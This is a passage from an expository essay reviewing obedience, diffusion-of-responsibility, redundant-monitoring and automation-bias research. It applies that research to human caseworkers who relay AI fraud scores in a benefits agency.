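The estimate for indirectness is much less reliable than it looks, because only one version of the experiment tested indirect harm. The regression in effect compares the 37 of 40 participants who went to the maximum in that version with the rate the model predicts for a similar version with direct shocks, so the coefficient includes the effect of anything else unusual about that version. For example, a colleague sat with the participant and obeyed to the end, yet Haslam et al. coded the version as having no group pressure to obey. In another version, where two actors pressed the participant to continue, 29 of 40 went to the maximum. An obedient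 colleague may therefore explain some of the rise that the regression attributes to indirectness. The estimates for refusing peers, disagreeing experimenters and friends as victims have the same weakness, since each comes from a single version.

Even the raw counts should be read with some caution. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script, and many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, which would have given them less reason to stop. If some versions were harder to believe than others, as Milgram's notes suggest, part of the variation in the table reflects those doubts rather than obedience.

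### Transmitters and executants

Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann tested relaying more directly in 1974, with Australian students. They split the teacher's role in Milgram's experiment between a transmitter, who passed on the experimenter's orders, and an executant, who pressed the switch. Of the transmitters, 54% continued to the maximum shock, compared with 28% of the executants.

This is better evidence than Milgram's single version because the transmitter actually relayed orders, and both roles faced the same authority and the same victim. It suggests that the person in the middle of a chain is a weaker check than the person at the end, who has to carry out the harmful act. In the benefits chain, the collections officer would then be more likely to object than the team leader, if the officer knew enough about the case to see a reason to object.

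Kilham and Mann's transmitters obeyed less often than Milgram's ordinary teachers, so the percentages should not be taken as typical. The useful result is the gap between the roles. The study would be hard to repeat now because ethics committees accept only milder versions of the procedure. For example, in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) stopped at 150 volts.

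### Measuring the sense of agency

Counting shocks does not show how people experience what they do, so later researchers have studied the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. Felt responsibility is related but has more to do with the outcome.

People asked about their sense of agency may give the answer that makes them look good, but an indirect measure is harder to fake. When people act voluntarily, the time between the action and its effect seems shorter to them than when somebody else moves their hand, which psychologists call intentional binding. In a typical trial, the participant presses a key, hears a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and guesses the delay. Longer guesses imply a weaker sense of agency.

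Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, used this measure on pairs of women who took turns as agent and victim, this time with real harm. The agent could earn five pence by taking money from the other woman or, in a second group, by giving her a painful shock. Agents who chose freely guessed an average delay of 370 milliseconds. When the experimenter stood beside them and gave orders, the average was 437 milliseconds, about the same as when the experimenter pushed the agent's finger onto the key. The guesses were longer whether the order was to harm or to refrain, so the effect came from taking orders rather than doing harm.

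In a second experiment, Caspar and colleagues also asked 20 participants to rate their responsibility. The ratings fell from 87% for free choices to 35% under orders. They add that their results do not justify the defence of "only obeying orders", because society can still expect people to resist.

In the first of these experiments, the free choices always came before the orders, so practice or boredom could have changed the guesses. The same laboratory later varied the sequence and still found the effect.

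### Commanders, agents and intermediaries

*Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested whether people who give orders feel more responsible for the act when those who obey feel less so. Groups of three women rotated between commander, agent and victim. Agents guessed intervals of 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when the commander told them what to do. Commanders guessed 475 when they watched a free agent and 477 when they gave the orders, so they did not gain the sense of agency that the agents lost.

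The commanders nevertheless rated their responsibility at 81.5%. The researchers suspect that the commanders reported what they thought they ought to feel. The ratings probably reflect more than that, because in a second experiment they closely followed how much control the commanders actually had. Commanders gave a rating of 90% when the agent had to obey, 64% when the computer matched their choices to instructions at random, and 42% when the agent was free to ignore them.

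The two experiments gave opposite results on who does more harm. In the first, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than they gave as free agents (29.2). In the second, they gave more as agents (36.3) than they ordered as commanders (31.3). The victim in the second experiment could not tell whether the agent or the commander had made the decision, and the researchers speculate that agents hid behind the commander's instruction. If so, it matters whether the victim can tell who decided, which a claimant who receives an unexplained letter from the collections office cannot do.

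*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) added the intermediary, the role closest to a human relay. Participants sat alone, watched the victim's hand on a screen, and pressed a button that told someone else to deliver the shock. As commanders, they made their own decisions and gave the order to either a human or a simple robot. As intermediaries, they passed the experimenter's orders on to a human. They earned five cents for each shock. The table gives the averages for the 48 people in the paper's second experiment.

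| Role | Felt responsibility | Shocks sent in 60 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding a robot | 86.2% | 22.6 |
| Commanding a human | 75.6% | 22.5 |
| Intermediary | 55.8% | 27.5 |

The finding that intermediaries feel less responsible is solid, since an earlier group of 38 people gave almost the same rating (56.2%). The gap between commanding a robot and commanding a human is less certain, because the two ratings were practically equal in the earlier group (82% and 81%). The gap does fit the idea that people can share responsibility with another person but not with a machine.

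The time measure showed no difference between the three roles. Only 28 people gave usable data for it, and no participant delivered the shocks in person, so it is impossible to tell whether the sense of agency was equally strong or equally weak in all three roles. The result does show that felt responsibility can fall by 30 percentage points without a detectable change in the time measure, which is supposed to be harder to fake. Citations of these studies are therefore clearer when they specify whether they mean felt responsibility or the time measure.

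Intermediaries sent more shocks than commanders, but this does not show that relaying makes people crueller, because the experimenter ordered intermediaries to send 30 shocks, while commanders could choose any number. Thirteen of the 48 intermediaries disobeyed on some trials. Three of them sometimes withheld ordered shocks and sometimes called for shocks that the experimenter had not ordered. The other ten disobeyed to spare the victim, telling the human agent not to give a shock that the experimenter had ordered. About a fifth of the intermediaries therefore acted as a check at least some of the time, though nobody had asked them to. Commanders who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks. Feeling responsible may restrain people, or considerate people may just feel more responsible.

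The same paper includes a brain-imaging experiment, from which Caspar and colleagues conclude that commanders and intermediaries respond less to the victim's pain than people who give the shock themselves. This comparison is weak because the people who gave the shocks themselves were a separate group from an earlier study. Also, only 23 of the 40 people in the new study provided usable scans. The researchers had to exclude 12 because they gave too few shocks, which removed many of the most reluctant participants. Within the new study, responses to the victim's pain did not differ between the three roles.

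Intermediaries scored lower than agents who chose freely on a pattern of brain activity that tracks the sight of other people's pain. They did not score reliably lower than agents who acted under orders, and that second comparison is the one that separates relaying an order from carrying one out. The difference could therefore come from having no choice rather than from being one step further from the harm.

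The robot in these experiments only received orders. When people relay an AI's decisions, the machine is usually at the start of the chain, so the 86.2% figure is weak evidence of how responsible people feel when software tells them what to do.

### Cadets, and advice from a machine

Most participants so far were students or members of the public with no experience of a chain of command. In a 2025 study described in Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*, Cleeremans and collaborators repeated the comparison of free and ordered shocks in a brain scanner, with 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians. Participants' time estimates implied a weaker sense of agency under orders, and the researchers found no difference between cadets and civilians. They infer that people's everyday environment has little influence on how the brain handles such decisions.

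A moderate difference could easily have gone undetected in groups this small. Cadets are also unusual soldiers, because they train to take responsibility for their actions. Cleeremans points out that an earlier study found a weaker sense of agency among people of low military rank. A collections officer who receives a name and a sum is more like a private than a cadet.

A Belgian study, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to the situation of someone who acts on AI output. Cadets play drone operators, watching a radar screen that shows the positions of allied troops and sometimes an enemy. If the operator leaves the enemy alone, five allies die, while an attack kills the enemy but may also kill allies nearby. The computer either gives no help, provides processed information or makes a recommendation. The researchers had reason to expect this help to have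 an effect, since the sense of agency fell as automation increased in an earlier flight simulation.

In their follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets worked without an AI, with an aggressive one and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced what they did in the morally difficult trials, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one. Apparently people hand over some of the responsibility even when the AI's advice is to hold back.

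The time estimates again differed from the reports of responsibility, and indicated a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult trials. A hard choice may hold people's attention even when they report less responsibility for it. The cadets had an adviser but made the decision themselves, so they had more power than a team leader who can only sign or refuse.

### Displaced responsibility or shared purpose

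The classic explanation for these results is Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which includes two ways people come to feel less responsible. In displacement, they attribute their actions to an authority that told them to act. In diffusion, they spread the responsibility over everyone who took part. Milgram's own explanation resembled displacement. He thought his participants had entered an "agentic state", and *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) quotes him as saying that a person in this state feels responsible to the authority but not for the content of what the authority prescribes.

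The ratings in Caspar's and Salatino's studies are what Bandura would expect, but Milgram's data fit Bandura's account less well. After the sessions, Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the learner, the experimenter and themselves. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, those who had obeyed fully assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. They still defend the agentic state, arguing that people who have just hurt someone have begun to reproach themselves by the time they fill in a form.

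Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam offer a rival account called engaged followership. In *Working Toward the Experimenter*, they and Joanne Smith argue that people who do harm for a leader actively identify with that leader and work towards goals they think the leader wants. On this view, Milgram's participants continued because they believed in the science. *Shock Treatment*, which is about a restaging of the experiments, links this account to historians' finding that Eichmann showed zeal and initiative.

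Haslam and Reicher's best evidence concerns how the instructions were worded. Milgram's experimenter had four standard prompts. Only the last, which told participants they had no choice, was plainly an order, and it always led to refusal. The University of Queensland (2014) reported a similar result from a later study by Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney, in which the most effective instruction was an appeal to the value of the research.

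Grzyb and Dolinski answer most of this. The fourth prompt contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked, which is reason enough to refuse. The later study took place online and nobody in it got hurt. When other researchers presented the procedure as a commercial marketing test, people obeyed just as often as they did for science. This last objection is the strongest, because few people identify with market research.

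The two accounts predict different behaviour from people who relay AI outputs. Suppose a caseworker privately thinks the agency's campaign against fraud is excessive. If displacement is the main mechanism, the caseworker will still confirm most flags when the findings seem to be the model's, but fewer when they appear as the caseworker's own. If engaged followership is right, the caseworker's doubts matter more than who appears as the author. This caseworker will resist, while a colleague who believes in the campaign will confirm the flags and look for evidence that the model missed. Such extra effort is the best way to tell the two accounts apart, because someone who only wants to shed responsibility has no reason to do more than the job requires.

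An agency could test this with two groups of caseworkers. For one group, it would change who appears to have made the finding, and for the other, it would change how the training describes the purpose of the work. Both mechanisms may well operate in the same office.

One experiment suggests that people seek out machines to share responsibility with. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and a recipient, and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave away significantly less, and people who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. This supports the idea that people displace responsibility onto the AI, although some participants may have decided to keep the money first and attributed responsibility to it afterwards.

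A third explanation is more encouraging about human relays. Milgram noticed that participants dreaded being rude to the experimenter's face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of his conditions in which an average of 11% went to the end when they could stop without starting a confrontation, against 55% when they could not. A caseworker can override a fraud score without confronting anybody, at least until a manager asks why, so people may find it easier to refuse software than a superior standing beside them. However, *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in the military, cites work in which robot authority figures drew about as much obedience as human ones. A robot in the room does have more social presence than the on-screen numbers that make up most office scores.

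### How far the results carry over to an office

The largest difference between the laboratory and the office is that people in the laboratory can tell the order is harmful. Milgram's participants heard a man scream, and Caspar's had felt the same shock themselves. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* describes obedience as typically involving a demand that the person sees as immoral and a feeling of conflict about it. A caseworker who confirms a wrong flag usually thinks it is right and feels no conflict. The experiments therefore apply best to people who already suspect something is wrong, such as a caseworker who has seen the same doubled wage entry in five files and must decide whether to confirm the sixth.

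The kind of authority also differs. Milgram eventually accepted that his experimenter had two kinds, as the person in charge and as a presumed expert. Blass showed students a film of a participant giving shocks and asked them to rank six explanations for his obedience. They ranked the experimenter's expertise and his right to give instructions highest, with almost equal scores. In an office, these can be split between a model that appears to have the expertise and a manager who has the right to give instructions.

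Expertise can also help a person refuse. Blass describes one of Milgram's participants, an electrical engineer who stopped at 255 volts. When the experimenter assured him that the shocks did no permanent damage, he replied that he had had shocks himself and knew what they did. A caseworker who understands wage records might similarly use that knowledge to challenge a fraud score, but a team leader who sees only names and sums lacks the information to do so.

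Other differences between the laboratory and an office could make resistance more or less likely. Haslam and Perry (2014) note that Milgram's participants were alone in the laboratory, whereas people outside it can find allies. Only 4 of 40 participants went to the end when two peers refused, so office staff who talk to each other could resist much more often than the baseline suggests. Office workers also have days to think, but they handle so many cases that each one gets little attention. They also have salaries to lose, whereas the experimenters' volunteers risked only an awkward moment by walking out.

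Contact with the person affected may make people a little more reluctant to follow harmful orders. Grzyb and Dolinski had half of their 80 participants teach the learner before testing him. Of those who had taught him, 77.5% went to the last switch, compared with 90% of those who had only tested him. That difference could be due to chance, but those who had taught him also needed more prompts from the experimenter, a statistically significant difference. A caseworker who once helped a claimant fill in the form might likewise hesitate longer but still confirm the flag.

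Each of these experiments also had at most one person relaying the order. The benefits chain has several people in a row, and the experiments cannot show whether felt responsibility keeps falling with each added person or stays at about the level of Caspar's intermediaries.

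## Why more reviewers can mean less review

An agency that worries about wrong decisions will often add another reviewer, who may catch errors that the others miss. But when people in the chain know that more people are involved, they may decide that their own choice makes little difference, or that someone else will do the checking. Economists have measured how people act when their choice is unlikely to matter, and human-factors psychologists, who study how people work with machines, have measured how carefully people check when a colleague is checking too.

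### When one yes is enough

A person is pivotal if their choice alone changes the outcome. Someone who is not pivotal can use the replacement excuse, that somebody else would have done it anyway. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal Enron's losses. He said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, but that this did not excuse him.

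To test the excuse, the researchers offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, ten euros each for agreeing to the death of healthy mice. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. Then 124 of them decided alone, each about one mouse, and the other 128 decided in groups of eight, each group about eight mice. Group members chose at the same time, and each one who agreed received ten euros whatever the others did. If even one agreed, all eight mice died.

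Of the participants who decided alone, 46.0% agreed to the killing, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group had at least one member who agreed, so all the groups' mice died. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have gassed, but participants learned this only afterwards.

The rise from 46% to 100% of mice killed overstates how much groups corrupted their members, because most of the extra deaths come from a rule that let one person decide for eight. If people in groups had agreed only as often as people deciding alone, a group of eight would still have spared its mice less than 1% of the time (0.54⁸ ≈ 0.007). The effect on people's willingness is the 12.6-point difference, which is probably an underestimate because a group member who agreed was agreeing to eight deaths instead of one.

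### The chance of being pivotal

Suppose each of the other seven members agrees with probability p, independently of the rest. A refusal saves the mice only if all seven also refuse, so the chance that it makes a difference is (1 − p)⁷. If p is 0.3, most members would refuse, but the chance is still only 0.7⁷, or about 8%.

Falk and colleagues turn this into a decision rule. Let ten euros be worth 1 to a participant, let c be how bad they consider the deaths on the same scale, and let q be their estimate of the chance that they are pivotal. Agreeing is worth 1 − c. Refusing is worth −(1 − q)c, because the mice die anyway with probability 1 − q. A participant who cares only about consequences therefore agrees when c ≤ 1/q. Someone deciding alone has q = 1 and refuses if the deaths matter more to them than ten euros. A participant with q = 0.08 refuses only if the deaths matter more than about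 twelve times as much as the money. Each person who gives in also makes the others less likely to be pivotal, which strengthens their excuse for agreeing.

Participants' beliefs fit this rule. Those who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal agreed much more often (a rank correlation of −0.54). However, they stated their beliefs after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice, and those who agreed may have assumed that others would too. About 18% of those who saw no chance of being pivotal refused anyway, presumably because they thought agreeing to the killing was wrong even if it made no difference.

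### The charity version

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping ten euros and giving fifteen to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups of eight, if any member kept the money, the charity lost the whole group's donation of 120 euros. In another version, the eight people chose in turn, knowing what those before them had done. The table shows the share who kept the money.

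| Version | Alone | Groups choosing at once | Groups choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46.0% | 58.6% | Not tested |
| Charity, first round | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |
| Charity, second round | About 40% | 70.8% | 86.3% |

After learning whether their group's donation had survived, participants played a second round they hadn't expected. People in groups became more selfish, while people deciding alone hardly changed. Those whose estimate of their chance of being pivotal fell by ten percentage points were about four points more likely to take the money in the second round. This is better evidence that beliefs drive the choice than the correlation in the mouse experiment. Falk and colleagues also paid 87 outsiders to predict the chance of being pivotal, and the outsiders' average guess was close to the participants' own. Both were far too high, so participants with more accurate estimates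 would probably have behaved more selfishly.

The high figure for groups choosing in turn, 72.1%, is mostly an effect of the rule. In the first round, 153 of the 240 people chose after someone had already destroyed the donation, and 145 of them took the money, which by then cost the charity nothing. Of the 87 who could still save the donation, 28 (32%) took the money, no higher a share than among people deciding alone. People who can see that the outcome is still open may therefore behave about as well in a chain as they do alone, at least at first. In the second round, 76.7% of those who chose first took the money.

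Some people also seem to want to be less pivotal. In Falk and Szech's *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2016), an earlier version of the work, participants deciding alone could choose any probability that their mouse would die and received that percentage of twenty euros. More than 30% chose a probability between 0 and 100%, and they took longer to decide than the others. Falk and Szech think the uncertainty let these participants take some money and keep a good opinion of themselves, though some may just have been compromising between the money and the mouse's life. A caseworker who sends a doubtful file to a colleague for a second signature may get similar comfort.

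### When one no is enough

The benefits chain works the opposite way, because either the caseworker or the team leader can stop the deduction by refusing. A refusal changes the outcome unless someone later would have stopped the case anyway. If k people still have to approve, and each approves with probability a, a refusal changes the outcome with probability aᵏ. That probability is 98% for a caseworker whose team leader signs 98% of cases, and 100% for the team leader, who signs last.

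In the mouse groups, a refusal mattered less as the others became more willing to go along, but in a chain where anyone can stop the case, a refusal matters more when later people approve everything. A caseworker in such a chain cannot truthfully say that somebody else would have done it, but may be tempted to say that the team leader will catch any mistake. That is least true in offices where team leaders sign cases in bulk.

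Rerouting refused batches restores the replacement excuse. Suppose the agency has four team leaders, and its software passes a refused batch from one to the next until someone signs. One signature out of four is now enough, as one vote out of eight was for the mice. If each of the other three leaders signs 90% of the time, the first leader's refusal stops the batch only one time in a thousand (0.1³). The organisation chart still shows one signature per batch. A manager can produce the same effect informally by giving awkward files to whichever caseworker complains least.

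The calculation assumes that the other leaders learn nothing from the refusal. If the first leader's reasons are passed on with the batch and reduce each colleague's chance of signing to 30%, the refusal succeeds 34% of the time (0.7³). So whether the excuse is true depends partly on whether the system records why people refuse.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Being pivotal matters only if the reviewer notices the error. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of wrong flags. If three reviewers work independently, a wrong flag gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time.

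Reviewers are independent when one reviewer's mistake does not make the next more likely to make the same one. People who read the same file are rarely independent. Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of all errors, but 30% of errors are invisible to all of them, such as a doubled wage entry that looks like two real payments. Each reviewer then catches 60 out of every 70 visible errors, or about 86%. Together they miss only 0.3% of the visible errors but all of the invisible ones, so about 30% of errors get through.

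Reviewers may also check less carefully because others are checking too. If each of the three catches only 25% of the errors, together they miss 0.75³ = 42%, slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss alone. The table applies these rates to the 600 wrong flags in the invented chain.

| Reviewers | Errors missed | Wrong debts |
|---|---|---|
| One, catching 60% | 40% | 240 |
| Three independent, each catching 60% | 6.4% | 38 |
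| Three, each catching 60%, with 30% of errors invisible | 30.2% | 181 |
| Three independent, each relaxing to 25% | 42.2% | 253 |
| Three, each relaxing to 25%, with 30% of errors invisible | 48.6% | 292 |

Three reviewers catch fewer errors than one only if each becomes much less careful. They break even when each catches about 26% of errors, less than half the rate each would achieve alone. Shared blind spots make extra reviewers less useful sooner. If 30% of errors are invisible to every reviewer, adding a third prevents only about seven wrong debts. A phone call to the employer might expose errors that no number of reviewers could find in the file.

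### Experiments on shared checking

Social loafing is when people put less effort into a task because they share it. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, looked for it among 36 people operating a simulated chemical plant. One of their tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data, with 144 chances to do so in 48 minutes. People with sole responsibility made an average of 112 full checks, while those who believed a partner was also checking made an average of 85.

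The partners' combined checks covered 125 diagnoses, which was not a statistically reliable improvement on one person. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, but their figures are also compatible with a smaller loss. Two people working independently, each as hard as the solo operators, would have covered about 137 diagnoses, so by this rough estimate loafing removed half of the possible gain. Because the automation never failed, the experiment measured effort rather than errors caught.

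*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found that people who shared the monitoring each detected 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and that two partners together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs again did better than one person. This supports making a named person responsible for each check.

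A second check clearly helped in a later study, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), in which people searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Inspectors in teams searched as long and as thoroughly as those working alone. Together, two inspectors found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one. Two independent solo inspectors would be expected to find 64%, slightly less than the teams found. Teams also raised more false alarms, three in 320 images compared with 1.6 for a solo inspector.

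In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were scripted to be correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then miss every target in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their work. Yet second inspectors found nearly as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone (3.1 of 9, against 3.2), and the teams' combined score was again much better than one person's. Each group had only about 20 people, so a moderate loss of attention could have gone undetected.

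The reliability of the first checker seems to matter. Cymek describes an earlier experiment on checking documents in which second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. This is a problem for AI oversight, because a fraud model accurate enough to be worth using also gives the caseworker little reason to check carefully.

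*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment in which people looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had checked them. The robot marked about 95% of the defects but missed five near the end. People checking after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Those checking after the robot still uncovered almost the whole surface of each board and rated their effort as high, which suggests that they looked at the defects without taking them in. Similarly, an agency that logs which documents its caseworkers open could record a full review even if the caseworkers paid little attention.

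The person had become a worse checker, but the robot and the person together probably still caught more defects than either would have caught alone. In the block containing the misses, the robot found 19 of 24 defects and the person found another 3.3 on average, for a total of about 22. People working alone would have found about 20, assuming they found defects at the same rate throughout.

### Double checks of medicines

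Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes observations by Westbrook and colleagues. Nurses followed the rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse primed the second, for example by giving the answer before the second had worked it out. Primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

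*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, reports that staff met a two-signature requirement with primed checks that were "performative at best". They were short of people and time, and some thought that repeated checks of familiar medicines were pointless. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is usually true, but if the first check missed an error, staff who reason this way will miss it again.

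*Opioid Room of Horrors* found that even in a simulation about opioid safety, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. The most common item was checking the dose, which 48% did. Adding a second person to such a routine provides little information beyond another signature.

Some evidence does favor double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links it to a 30% lower risk of a patient missing a dose. The prescriptions that staff double-checked may have differed from the rest, perhaps because they came from better-staffed shifts. A second person may also help more with forgotten doses than with wrong ones, since noticing that nobody has given a medicine does not require recalculating anything.

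A controlled experiment supports keeping reviewers apart. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they matched items than when they had to analyse and combine information. A caseworker deciding whether two wage entries record the same payment is doing the second, harder kind of task.

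### Whether observers accept the excuse

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, tested how far observers accept the replacement excuse. Participants read about a village where building a ship took one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. The ship was always built, and all three contributed equally. They differed only in how many others in the village could have done their job.

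Wu and Gerstenberg define replaceability as the probability that at least one substitute would have been available. With n substitutes, each available with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of being pivotal is (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that nobody else would have done the job. They predicted that observers would hold people less responsible as replaceability rose, and that the first substitute would make the most difference.

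Both predictions held, but the discount was limited. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model fitted to the first experiment predicts a rating of about 88 for a craftsperson with no possible substitute and about 60 for one whose replacement was certain. For 18 of the 50 people who rated craftspeople, a model in which substitutes made no difference fitted better. A second experiment found that people considered how likely each substitute was to be free, as well as how many there were. A third found the same pattern when the craftspeople themselves varied in how busy they were.

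These results are only indirect evidence about blame. Every outcome was good, and Wu and Gerstenberg only predict that the findings extend to harm. Other participants gave similar ratings to gears in a machine, which cannot deserve praise or blame, so the ratings probably reflect how much a part contributed to the result more than what anyone deserves. The ratings also don't measure whom people would punish. The estimate that observers reduce a person's share of responsibility by about a third when that person could have been replaced comes from judgments about a successfully built ship, so it may not apply to a caseworker who uses the replacement excuse after a harmful decision.

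## Whether reviewers correct the machine or refuse it

A human relay can protect people by catching an output that is factually wrong, such as a fraud score that counts the same month's pay twice. A relay can also refuse an output that is wrongful even though it contains no miscalculation, such as a penalty for every claimant who fails to answer a letter. Catching errors depends mostly on knowledge and attention, while refusing also takes a willingness to say no. Most of the evidence on catching errors is discouraging. The evidence on refusing is more encouraging, at least when relays can see that what they are asked to do is wrong.

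### Automation bias

Automation bias, or deferring to a machine instead of checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it. A caseworker who confirms fraud despite a letter explaining the doubled wage entry makes a commission error.

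Agreeing with a wrong output does not prove automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer.

Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced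 ones. Expertise therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it. Because the suggestions were simulated, the figures show how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. An agency adds the same kind of effort when it lets caseworkers confirm a flag with one click but requires a written explanation for every override.

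### Green's case against human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. People with real discretion often override the algorithm in the wrong cases. Meaningful input, in the documents, usually means that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that many officials already have the power to disagree and use it badly, that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that automation bias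 persists even after training.

Part of the problem is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one. The promise of human review also gives agencies a false sense of security about tools they would otherwise reject. Green says that if an algorithm is too unreliable to use alone and people cannot reliably correct it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

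The mismatch argument is weaker than it first appears, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine overall can still improve on its decisions by being right where the machine is wrong. Green mentions one exception, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

Green's proposed remedy would require an agency to publish evidence that its algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human review works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This is still reasonable even if some reviewers do well, because an agency cannot know in advance whether its own reviewers will.

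### A heart-sound AI that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, would notice when an AI they were using started to fail. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from the AI. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but set its actual accuracy at 90% for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and zero for the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further clue that something was broken.

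The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

A physician who followed every suggestion in the last block would have scored zero, so the 58% means that the physicians rejected more than half of the wrong advice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the human and the AI together beat the AI alone, or if they do at least as well as the human alone. In the first block the physicians scored below the AI's 90%. In the other three they beat the AI but did worse than physicians judging unaided.

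Half the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected this to help, but in the last block these physicians scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their unaided accuracy stayed stable throughout the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves rather than the machine.

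Some arithmetic shows why that was a sensible mistake. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. With only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. If the AI is 96% accurate, it is the one that is right in 86% of disagreements:

(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 0.86

If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60%, it is right in only 27% of the cases where it and the physician disagree. Judging first shows the physician that they disagree with the AI, but not whether the 96% figure still holds.

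Disagreements double from 22% of cases to 44%, which could reveal the fault. But in a block of ten sounds, that is a change from about two disagreements to about four, which is easy to attribute to chance. A hospital that compares thousands of cases would see the change clearly. Schlicker and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals and developers, who can monitor a system at scale, share the accountability for finding faults.

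The trial was small and covered one isolated task, with no patient to examine. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined wrong advice with mismatched images, so it is unclear which caused the final drop.

### When people ignore the machine

Other experiments found little or no deference. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed Australian trainee officers short videos of a person approaching a friendly soldier and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some videos carried correct or incorrect labels like those of an AI vision system. Among the first 54 participants, the labels had no statistically significant effect on the decisions. The researchers suspected the videos were too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 participants,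 but again found no significant effect.
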